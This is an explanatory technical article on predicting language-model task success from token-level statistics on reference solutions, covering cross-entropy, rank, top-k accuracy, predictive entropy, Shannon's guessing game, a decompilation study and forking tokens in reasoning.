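# Predicting task success from a language model's token predictions on reference solutions: entropy, top-k accuracy and expert-token rank

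## What a model's predictions on a worked solution can show

The usual way to find out whether a large language model can do a task is to have it write an answer and then grade that answer. Another way is to feed it a reference solution, written by a person or a stronger model, and record how it predicts each token from the ones before it. This produces a long list of probabilities without the model writing anything or anyone grading it. Researchers have started using these probabilities to forecast which models will succeed at tasks that are too hard or too expensive to test directly.

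### Tokens, predictions and cross-entropy

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added to the text, the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" gets 0.77.

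If the text actually continues with "all the", the model's cross-entropy on those two tokens is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave them. The logarithm term is about 0.82 for the probability 0.44 and about 0.26 for 0.77, so the average is 0.54. Lower is better. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so a few tokens with very low probabilities can outweigh many that the model predicted well.

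Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, is about 1.7 here. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens. Each number can be calculated from the other, so people use the terms loosely. Some charts label cross-entropy "log-perplexity", as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

Cross-entropy uses only the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the solution. The full distribution also shows how that token ranked among the alternatives and how evenly the probability was spread over them.

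### Reading a whole solution in one pass

A model writes text one token at a time. It picks a token from its distribution, adds it to the context and computes a new distribution. Each step depends on the one before, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 sequential steps.

Models like GPT, Claude and Llama are causal transformers. A transformer is a neural network that processes all the positions of its input in parallel, and "causal" means that the computation at each position can use only that position and the ones before it. Because the solution already exists, an experimenter can feed in the problem followed by the entire solution and get a next-token distribution at every position from a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network). The model predicts the solution's fortieth token at the position just before it, so the prediction can't depend on the fortieth token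 itself.

*Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting score. For a problem $x$ and a reference solution $y$, it is

$$U = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{j \in M} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $M$ is the set of solution positions that count and $y_{<j}$ is the part of the reference that comes before token $j$. This is cross-entropy with the sign flipped, so higher is better. The problem statement serves as context and earns no score of its own.

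This procedure is called teacher forcing. At every position the context is the true text, whatever the model would have written there. A model that would have gotten the fifth token wrong still sees the correct first five when it predicts the sixth. In ordinary generation, the wrong token would stay in the context and could spoil everything after it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) draws the same contrast, noting that later predictions under teacher forcing do not depend on what the model generated earlier. This makes the method attractive, but it is also a good reason to be suspicious of it, since in real use nobody corrects the model after each token.

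### Where graded answers run out

The standard measure of success on a benchmark is accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right. Models usually sample their tokens at random, so two attempts at the same problem can end differently. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, with pass@1 being ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Raising k can reveal ability that a single attempt would miss, but it requires generating and grading more answers, and it helps little when the chance per attempt is one in a million.

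Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that small models and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) can be indistinguishable by accuracy on difficult reasoning problems. If ten candidates each solve none of the problems, their scores can't show which is best. Scores just above zero are not much more informative. The 2025 AIME mathematics contest, one of the benchmarks in the study, has 30 problems, so a single lucky answer on one run raises the score by more than three percentage points.

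Grading can also be an obstacle. Some evaluations need human experts to judge the answers, some need a system that executes code, and some need an experiment. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, expects that a few worked solutions will always be easier to get than everything needed to test a model on the task. That seems right for mathematics and much of science, where people write down their reasoning anyway. It is less obvious for work that experts do without recording how they did it.

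Even when answers are easy to grade, generating them takes time. Patel and colleagues allowed each model up to 28,000 tokens per answer and averaged the results over five complete runs with different random seeds. On their cluster of four Nvidia H100 processors, one run took about 2 hours for a benchmark of 100 problems. Computing the statistics from reference solutions took under 5 minutes per evaluation. That is at least 24 times faster than one run and 120 times faster than all five, not counting the time needed to obtain the reference solutions, which for the reasoning benchmarks came from three large models with downloadable weights. The same solutions can be used for every candidate model, so the time spent obtaining them falls per candidate as the number of candidates grows.

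### Probable steps in a problem the model cannot solve

The central idea of Patel and colleagues is that a grade reduces a long chain of small decisions to one success or failure, and a model can be good at many of those decisions without getting through the whole chain. It may fail to solve a problem but still give high probability to the crucial steps when its context contains the correct earlier steps.

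A measure taken step by step can rise steadily while accuracy stays flat, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a solution has 20 points at which a model can go wrong, and the model makes the right choice at each with the same probability, independently of the others. With a probability of 0.5 per choice, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 0.7, it succeeds about once in 1,250. Over 100 problems and five seeds, both models would most likely score zero, even though one is hundreds of times more likely to succeed than the other. With 0.9, the model would solve about 12% of the problems. The example is simplified, since in real solutions choices depend on each other, models sometimes recover from mistakes, and most problems have more than one route to the answer.

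Some evidence also suggests that a partial solution can bring out ability that a model's unaided attempts miss. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a model the first 80% of the sentences of a human solution and withheld the rest, which usually contained the final answer. The model then solved an additional 5.85% of problems from the mathematics dataset OmniMath that it never solved under ordinary sampling. The gain is modest, and the first 80% may already have contained the hard part. The paper also warns that models take in human reasoning poorly when it relies on advanced tools or specialist insights outside their training data. A low probability on a reference solution could therefore reflect an unfamiliar method as much as a lack of ability.

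### Stages of training, and why general text is not enough

The version of the model run on the solution matters, because developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Many developers add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a more selective mix of text. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) gave science, mathematics and coding more weight in the mid-training of MAI-Thinking-1, as a foundation for later work on reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the training process rewards the good ones.

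A base model may have learned much of what a problem requires and still score badly on a graded test because it rambles or doesn't give its answer in the format the grader expects. Measuring its predictions on a reference solution avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write an answer. The method is therefore especially useful for checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, when developers want to know whether training is on track but can't yet properly test the model on its own answers.

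Measuring cross-entropy on general text would be simpler than using reference solutions, and AI companies do track it. In November 2026 OpenAI published such measurements for 13 of its base models, all on one fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants developers to adopt the measure as a common standard (2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It is a good guide to progress in pretraining, and Raschka finds it striking how well it still correlates with perceived real-world performance.

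But this cross-entropy, also called pretraining loss, measures only the base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which can change a model's capabilities substantially. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A reference solution avoids this limitation because it concerns the task the developer cares about, and the developer can run the finished model on it as easily as the base model.

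### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that token predictions "forecast success" can mean quite different things.

- **Which model is better?** Several models read the same solutions, and the statistics should put them in the order of their true scores.
- **Which task is harder?** One model reads solutions to different problems, and the statistics should show which of the problems will give it more trouble.
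- **Will this model solve this problem?** Here an ordering is not enough, and the statistics have to yield a probability of success, or at least a yes or no.

Comparing models is the easiest of the three. Every model predicts the same text, so a solution full of routine algebra raises all their scores and mostly leaves their ranking unchanged. Comparing problems is harder because the text differs from one problem to the next. A very hard problem may have a solution with one brilliant step and three pages of routine work, which makes its average token look easy. Predicting a single outcome is harder still, because one model can be better than another and both can still fail.

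Patel and colleagues mainly address the comparison of models, and they judge their rankings by Spearman correlation. To compute it, rank the models by the statistic, rank them again by their real benchmark scores, and take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each model. With $n$ models and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, with values near 0 when the orders are barely related. If a forecast ranks five models correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9. The measure ignores the size of the gaps between models, so it can be perfect even if all five perform very badly. It also requires benchmark scores that differ. If every model scores zero, there is no true order to compare with, so researchers can test a forecast only on tasks where some models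 succeed, or wait until later models do.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts the pass@k of the highest-compute model in a series from the performance of lower-compute ones. It tests three kinds of input: pretraining compute, the number of model parameters and training tokens, and the log probabilities that models assign to reference solutions. Because pass@k is a success rate on generated answers, predicting it requires more than ranking the models correctly.

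### Confidence in the model's own answer

Much research applies the same formulas to the model's own answers. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for example, uses the entropy, rank and cross-entropy of the model's output tokens, computed at the network's intermediate layers, to assess whether an answer is correct. This needs no reference solution, but the model must generate an answer first. A programming team could use such a signal to decide which generated code to check more closely.

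Low cross-entropy on a reference solution means that the model gave high probability to reasoning that somebody else wrote and that is, ideally, correct. On the model's own answer, it means only that the model gave high probability to the text it generated, which can happen even when the answer is wrong. If the model always picks its most probable token, every token of its answer has rank 1 in the final distribution, so rank gives no information about whether the answer is correct. Comparing two models' confidence in their own answers also means comparing scores on different texts.

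## Measuring agreement: probability, rank and top-k accuracy

A model's pass over a reference solution gives cross-entropy, as well as measures based on each reference token's rank and on the gap between its probability and that of the model's top guess. Which of two models scores better can depend on which measure we use.

### The scoring procedure

Scoring a solution takes five steps.

1. Join the problem and the reference solution into a single text and split it into tokens.
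2. Run the model over the whole text once. At every position it outputs a number, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.
3. Shift the outputs by one position. The output at position $t-1$ is the prediction for token $t$, so the output at the problem's last token goes with the solution's first token.
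4. Mask the problem, which means dropping every prediction for a token that belongs to it.
5. At each remaining position, look up the logit of the reference token and count the logits that are higher. The rank is that count plus one.

The shift is easy to forget. Without it, the score measures whether the model predicts that each token will immediately repeat, so even an excellent model scores very poorly.

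Logits and probabilities give the same rank, because softmax keeps the tokens in the same order. Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens with logits 3.1, 2.4, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the reference token has logit 2.0. Two logits are higher, so its rank is 3. The probabilities are about 0.52, 0.26, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.01, so the reference token adds about 1.75, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, to the cross-entropy sum.

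### Ties and memory

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, define a token's rank by counting only the tokens with strictly higher probability, so a reference token tied with others gets the best rank any of them could have. A model that gave every token the same probability would therefore get rank 1, the best possible, at every position, even though it couldn't distinguish the reference token from any other.

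No useful model's predictions are that flat, but ties among a few tokens occur when models run in low precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so logits between 16 and 32 can differ only in steps of one eighth. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision removes most of these ties. Deriving top-k accuracy from the rank also helps, because a sorting routine that returns exactly k tokens has to break ties and may leave out a reference token whose rank is within k.

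Memory is a bigger problem, because the model produces one logit for every vocabulary entry at every position. In *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026), a batch of 16 texts with 2,048 tokens each and a vocabulary of 65,536 needed 8 GB for the logits alone. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) points out that cross-entropy uses only one target logit per position, but the other logits must still be computed because softmax sums over the whole vocabulary and the rank requires a comparison with every entry.

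The solution is to process the positions in chunks. The network's last step produces the large array of logits by multiplying a fairly short vector at each position by a large matrix. A program can keep the short vectors, compute the logits for one chunk, save the few statistics it needs and discard those logits before starting the next chunk. The results are the same, since each position's statistics depend only on its own logits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for comparing two models' distributions over the full vocabulary.

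Working in chunks can save a lot of memory. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) reports peak memory of 85.2 GiB for a training loss on about 32,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 131,072, and 5.45 GiB for a version that works in chunks throughout. Scoring needs less memory than training. The 32-bit logits for a text of that length would take 16 GiB all at once, or half a GiB in chunks of 1,024 positions. The way higher values are counted can use up some of the memory saved. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the function that does this makes extra copies of its input unless the user compiles it into an optimized form, according to the documentation.

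Storing only the 20 highest logits at each position would also save memory, but then every rank beyond 20 would be unknown.

### What each measure rewards

Patel and colleagues compute several measures of agreement at each position and average each one over the solution. The table shows these measures for the five-token example.

| Measure | Value at one position | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | minus the log of the reference token's probability | 1.75 |
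| Top-k accuracy | 1 if the rank is k or better, otherwise 0 | 0 for k = 1 or 2; 1 for k = 3 or 5 |
| Rank | 1 plus the number of more probable tokens | 3 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank | 0.33 |
| Margin | highest probability minus the reference token's | 0.35 |
| Wrong-confidence | highest probability if the top guess is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0.52 |

Top-1 accuracy, the easiest to interpret, is the share of positions at which the reference token is the model's most probable token. Larger values of k give credit for near misses, which seems fair when a solution could have used "so" or "therefore" equally well. But top-k accuracy treats a reference token with a probability of 0.99 the same as one that barely ranks in the top k.

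Rank distinguishes small misses from large ones. Reciprocal rank does too, but it is most sensitive to changes near the top. Moving the reference token from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers it by 0.5, while moving the token from rank 40 to rank 4,000 lowers it by less than 0.025.

Margin and wrong-confidence measure how strongly the model favored a different token. Both are zero when the reference token comes first. They differ most when the top token and the reference token have nearly equal probabilities. If the top token has a probability of 0.51 and the reference token 0.49, the prediction is almost correct by margin, which is only 0.02, but a fairly confident error by wrong-confidence, which is 0.51.

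Measures based only on rank don't depend on a model's overall confidence. Doubling all five logits in the example makes the distribution more peaked. The reference token's probability falls from 0.17 to 0.08 and its cross-entropy rises from 1.75 to 2.51, but its rank is still 3. This independence from confidence could be an advantage when comparing models from different developers, since one model may be more confident than another without being more capable.

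Whether rank or probability better predicts what a model will generate depends on the decoding method. *LLM Microscope* describes rank as a more direct guide than probability to the token that a decoding algorithm is likely to produce. This is clearly right if the algorithm always takes the top token. If it samples from the unmodified distribution, the chance of producing a token is its probability, so rank adds no information.

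### Two models with the same cross-entropy

Suppose two models score a two-token reference solution. Model A gives the first token a probability of 0.90 (rank 1) and the second 0.01 (rank 40). Model B gives both tokens a probability of 0.095, with the first at rank 2 and the second at rank 3.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.355 | 2.354 | almost equal |
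| Top-1 accuracy | 50% | 0% | A |
| Top-5 accuracy | 50% | 100% | B |
| Mean rank | 20.5 | 2.5 | B |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.51 | 0.42 | A |

Model A gives the first reference token a high probability and the second a very low one. Model B ranks neither token first but ranks both near the top. Cross-entropy does not distinguish the two models because it depends only on the product of the two token probabilities, which is about 0.009 for both.

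The margins depend on how probable the best wrong token was, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose A's top guess at the second position had a probability of 0.30, giving it a mean margin of 0.145. If B's top guesses had probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, its mean margin is 0.455 and A looks better. If they had 0.12 and 0.11, B's mean margin is 0.02 and B looks better. The ranking by mean wrong-confidence reverses in the same way.

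The right verdict depends on how the model is used and whether the mismatched tokens matter. If every token matters and the model always writes its first choice, both models fail. If something else, such as a program that tests partial answers, can choose among a few options at each step, B is the better starting point. If the second token is a variable name that A would have replaced with an equally good one, A may still be able to solve the task.

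### Why a few tokens dominate the mean rank

A rank can be as large as the vocabulary, so one badly ranked token can outweigh all the others in a solution's mean rank. If a model ranks 999 tokens of a 1,000-token solution first and the remaining one 50,000th, its mean rank is about 51. A model that ranked every token tenth would have a mean rank of 10 and look five times better, although it never ranked the right token first.

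The odd token could be a typo, a rare name or an unusual symbol. Even if it is an important step, the difference between rank 5,000 and rank 50,000 is weak evidence about ability, since the model would almost never produce the token at either rank.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem while trying to predict how well a model would reason after training on another model's worked solutions. Their score divides the average rank of a solution's tokens by the tokens' average negative log probability. They tested it on five models, each trained on solutions from 11 teachers. The score's Spearman correlation with later performance averaged 0.86 in absolute value when every rank above 100 was cut to 100, and 0.70 without the cut. A limit of 500 gave 0.82, and a limit of 50 gave 0.70. The score predicts what a model will learn from a solution rather than measuring what it can already do, but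 extreme ranks distort the average in both cases.

Cross-entropy has a milder version of the problem. Lowering a token's probability a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only doubles its penalty. Even so, top-1 accuracy can be much steadier. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured GPT-J on randomly chosen 256-token passages. Its top-1 accuracy was 58.0% ± 0.9 percentage points, and its perplexity was 12.5 ± 4.4. Part of the uncertainty in perplexity comes from taking the exponential of cross-entropy, which magnifies the effect of the worst passages.

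### Shannon's guessing game

The use of ranks is much older than language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon wanted to estimate the entropy of English, meaning the average number of binary digits per letter that the most efficient code would need. People can't report a probability for every possible next letter, but they can guess. So Shannon had a person guess each letter of an unfamiliar passage until the guess was right, then move on to the next. Spaces counted as a 27th letter.

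In one passage of 102 symbols, the person guessed correctly on the first try 79 times and on the second try 8 times, and needed more than five guesses only 8 times. The number of guesses is the rank of the correct symbol in the person's own ordering, so the 79 correct first guesses give a top-1 accuracy of 77%.

Shannon then imagined an identical twin who would always make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of guess numbers, the twin could reconstruct the passage by guessing that many times at each point. The list therefore contains as much information as the text, and its statistics are simpler because most of its entries are 1. Let $q_i$ be the share of letters that an ideal predictor, one that always guesses in order of true probability, finds on guess $i$, with $q_{28}=0$. Shannon proved that the entropy per letter, $F$, given the same amount of preceding text, satisfies

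$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The bounds differ because guess numbers don't measure how confident the predictor was, so two texts can have identical ranks even when one is much more predictable. Suppose 80% of letters take one guess, 10% take two and 10% take three. This could happen if the three most likely letters always had probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits per letter, the upper bound. It could also happen if the next letter were certain 70% of the time and an even three-way choice the other 30%, which gives 0.48 bits, the lower bound.

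With about 100 letters of context, Shannon's subject guessed the next letter correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 trials, and the bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. With no context, the bounds were about 3.2 and 4.0. The samples were small, and the proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal predictor, which a human subject is not. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the lower bound was loose enough to more than offset human mistakes. The upper bound holds even for a poor predictor.

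The computer scientist Matt Mahoney later simulated the game with a text-compression program, which allowed estimates from ranks to be compared with the program's actual probabilities. Even with about 731,000 characters, the ranks alone only placed the entropy between 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character, a range of about one bit. The program's probabilities gave 2.06 bits per character.

Language models also output probabilities, so researchers no longer have to infer entropy from guesses. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated Shannon's guessing game with four models and measured the probability each gave to the true text. With 100 characters of context, the entropy estimates fell within Shannon's bounds, and they kept decreasing slowly as the context grew to around 10,000 characters.

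People are now much worse than language models at predicting the next token. In a study by Shlegeris and colleagues, 60 participants made a total of 18,530 guesses at the next token of web text and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, a 2020 model. People aren't used to guessing fragments of words, and the gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words.

### Ranks in decompilation

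In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) used ranks to investigate why models fail at decompilation. A decompiler tries to recover source code from the machine instructions a compiler made from it. The original source code serves as the reference solution.

The study used two models from the LLM4Decompile series. One reads assembly code, a readable listing of the machine instructions, and the other reads the rough C-like code from Ghidra, a conventional decompiler. The study tested both models on HumanEval-Decompile, which contains short self-contained functions, and ExeBench, which contains functions from real projects. It scored 100 functions for each pairing of model and benchmark.

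| Benchmark and input | Rank 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Decompile, Ghidra | 80.9% | 93.7% | 95.6% | 15.8 |
| HumanEval-Decompile, assembly | 87.5% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 5.5 |
| ExeBench, Ghidra | 87.3% | 97.1% | 98.1% | 6.2 |
| ExeBench, assembly | 82.2% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 10.1 |
| Average | 84.5% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 9.4 |

A few tokens can account for most of the mean rank. In the first configuration, the mean is 15.8, and tokens in the top ten would contribute less than 2 of that even if each had the worst rank its group allowed. The remaining 4.4% of tokens must therefore have an average rank above 300.

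Agreement also depended on the kind of token. Structural tokens such as brackets and semicolons came first in the model's ranking 88.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for identifiers (the names of variables, functions and types) and 73.8% for keywords, the lowest rate. Compilation discards most names and some keywords, such as "const", so the model has to guess them. All disagreements with the reference count equally, even though a different variable name usually does no harm if the program uses it consistently, while a wrong number can break the program.

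The researchers then had the models write 100 candidate programs per input and ran the benchmark's tests on them. The next table gives the success rate for different ways of choosing one candidate. The last column is the share of inputs with at least one correct candidate, which corresponds to pass@100.

| Benchmark and input | Random choice | Lowest perplexity | Test-guided | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
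| HumanEval-Decompile, Ghidra | 68.2% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 92.7% |
| HumanEval-Decompile, assembly | 47.0% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 80.4% |
| ExeBench, Ghidra | 69.5% | 70.4% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 59.4% | 65.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |

Choosing the candidate that the model itself gave the lowest perplexity beat random choice by 1 to 8 percentage points. Test-guided selection came within half a percentage point of the maximum on ExeBench, but it ran the candidates on the benchmark's own test assertions. Mächtle and colleagues acknowledge that people who reverse-engineer software rarely have such tests.

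### Are the correct programs "already present"?

Mächtle and colleagues conclude that the outputs a model can produce typically include correct programs, and that the main difficulty is picking them out. The sampling results support this well for short functions with Ghidra input. At least one of the model's samples was correct for 92.7% of inputs, while a randomly chosen sample was correct 68.2% of the time.

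The ranks are much weaker evidence. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the model could in principle output any program, and what matters is how often it outputs a correct one. The ranks were also measured with the preceding reference code given to the model. Even then, if 95.6% of tokens are in the top five, a function of 100 tokens will have four or five on average that are not. Those tokens might be harmless names or they might be essential, and only running the program would show which.

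The sampling results are also less favourable than they first appear, because the rates exclude inputs for which none of the 100 candidates compiled. This has little effect on HumanEval-Decompile, where 634 and 640 of the 656 inputs remained. On ExeBench, only 774 of 1,000 inputs remained with Ghidra input and 428 with assembly. Counting the excluded inputs as failures lowers the share with a correct candidate from 86.8% to 67% for Ghidra and from 75.7% to 32% for assembly. With ExeBench assembly, the reference token was in the top five 94.5% of the time, but about two thirds of the inputs had no correct program among their candidates.

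Better ranks also didn't reliably go with more correct programs. On HumanEval-Decompile, the assembly model did better on every measure of agreement, but the Ghidra model produced a correct candidate for more inputs. On ExeBench, the Ghidra model did better on both agreement and correct candidates. These results show that a high top-five rate can't replace testing whole programs, but with only two comparisons, and models that differ in size and input, they don't show that ranks are useless for forecasting.

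Another experiment in the study suggests that the quality of the candidates matters, as well as how one is selected. The researchers trained the Ghidra model further on programs deliberately scrambled, or obfuscated, to make them hard to analyze. On 1,000 obfuscated test programs, success with test-guided selection rose from 79.5% to 88.8%. Test-guided selection had already found nearly every available correct candidate on ordinary ExeBench programs, so most of the gain probably came from the model writing correct programs for inputs where it had previously written none.

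## Predictive entropy: how uncertain the model is, and where

Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Unlike cross-entropy, rank and top-k accuracy, it does not depend on which token the reference solution contains. It can help locate the difficult points in a solution, but on its own it does not show whether the model is right.

### Entropy as a number of options

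The entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The five-token example from earlier, with probabilities of about 0.52, 0.26, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.01, has an entropy of 1.16. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, if every token is equally likely.

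The exponential of entropy is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of options. An even choice among $k$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln k$, whose exponential is $k$. In the five-token example, the exponential is 3.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

Very different distributions can have the same effective number. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and so does a distribution that strongly favors one token, with a probability of 0.85 on that token and 0.025 on each of six others.

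Entropy also depends on a model's overall confidence. Doubling the five logits in the example lowers the entropy from 1.16 to 0.76. Training that only makes a model more confident therefore lowers its entropy without improving its choices.

Patel and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size to get a number between 0 and 1. This is convenient when entropy serves as a weight, but the values are usually small because vocabularies are large. The same uncertainty also gets a different value when the vocabulary size changes. An even three-way choice scores 0.092 with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 0.106 with one of 32,000.

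Another variant uses only the $k$ most probable tokens. It rescales their probabilities to add up to one and computes the entropy of the result:

$$H_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat p_i \ln \hat p_i, \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{p_i}{p_1+\dots+p_k}$$

Top-$k$ entropy is computed over only the $k$ most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Its maximum is $\ln k$, or 2.30 for ten tokens. Using only these tokens saves storage and removes the effect of thousands of improbable ones, but occasionally it makes a very uncertain prediction look almost certain. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest evenly over 9,000 others. The full entropy is 8.5, but the top-10 entropy is only 0.07 because the leading token has nearly all of the probability within the top ten.

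### What the reference contributes

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the predicted distribution at a position, not of the token that appears there. The same word can therefore appear at a low-entropy position in one sentence and a high-entropy position in the next.

The entropy at each position in a reference solution depends only on the tokens before it. Replacing the fortieth token leaves the entropy at position 40 unchanged, though the cross-entropy there can change a lot. The replacement can affect entropy only from position 41 on, where it is part of the context. If a solution contains an unusual token, the entropy at that position therefore doesn't reflect it, although the model may be more uncertain afterward.

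If the next token were a random draw from the model's distribution, its average contribution to cross-entropy would equal the entropy. In the five-token example, the entropy is 1.16 and the actual reference token contributes 1.75. A difference at one token means little, but if cross-entropy exceeds entropy on average over a long solution, the model is overconfident about that text.

### Low entropy can be a mistake, and high entropy can be harmless

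The table shows four made-up predictions. In each, four tokens share all the probability.

| Situation | Probabilities | Entropy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.97 on the reference token, 0.01 on each of three others | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Confident error | 0.97 on a wrong token, 0.01 on the reference token and on each of two others | 0.17 | 4.61 |
| Several good continuations | 0.25 each on "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore" | 1.39 | 1.39 |
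| Confusion | 0.25 each on four numbers, only one of them correct | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A model can have the same entropy when it is confidently right as when it is confidently wrong, but cross-entropy with the reference token easily separates the two cases. Neither measure distinguishes a harmless choice of words from a guess among four numbers. Making that distinction requires knowing what the tokens mean or seeing what happens after each one.

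*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes a similar point about text that models generate during reinforcement learning, describing token entropy as "locally blind". A model can keep its entropy high by varying tokens that all look plausible but lead to invalid reasoning. Entropy measured over whole solutions has the same problem, because invalid solutions far outnumber valid ones and high entropy may only reflect variety among the invalid ones. Confident predictions can mislead in generated text too. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found long answers that were wrong despite low average entropy.

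Whether higher entropy is a good or bad sign can also depend on how capable the model already is. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives a condition for this from a simplified case. Suppose there is one correct option with probability $p$, and the wrong options always keep the same proportions among themselves. Then

$$H = H_{\text{bin}}(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

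where $H_{\text{bin}}(p)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ is the entropy among the wrong options. Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives

$$\frac{dH}{dp} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p} - H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Entropy therefore rises as the model improves if the first term is larger than the second, and falls if it is smaller.

When only one wrong answer is plausible, $H_{\text{wrong}}$ is zero. As the model improves from $p = 0.02$ to 0.5 and then to 0.98, its entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.69 and then falls back to 0.10. With five equally likely wrong answers, entropy rises only until $p$ reaches one sixth. The worst checkpoint in the study had a success rate of 2%. At that level, entropy rises with ability as long as the effective number of wrong options is below 49.

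The derivation treats success as if it depended on one choice, which the paper describes as an analogy. It still suggests that no single rule such as "lower entropy is better" can rank a set of models that includes both very weak and very strong ones.

### Forking tokens

At most positions in a chain of reasoning, a language model is almost certain of the next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answer problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and computed the entropy at more than a million positions in its answers. The entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 at 20%. An entropy of 0.672 is about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

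The researchers then looked at which frequent tokens had the highest and lowest average entropy. High-entropy tokens included words that connect steps or introduce a new assumption, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "assume". The researchers called these forking tokens because the reasoning can branch at them. Low-entropy tokens were often word endings, pieces of code or parts of mathematical expressions.

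To test whether the forks matter, they changed the temperature separately at the forks and at all other positions. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a higher value makes sampling more random. Lowering it at the forks hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked far better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. So some uncertainty seems to help a model at the forks but hurt it in the middle of a word or formula.

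They also tried reinforcement learning that updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 56.7%, compared with 45.6% after training on all tokens, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7%. The average rose from 61.4% to 64.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but only from 53.7% to 54.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results than either method.

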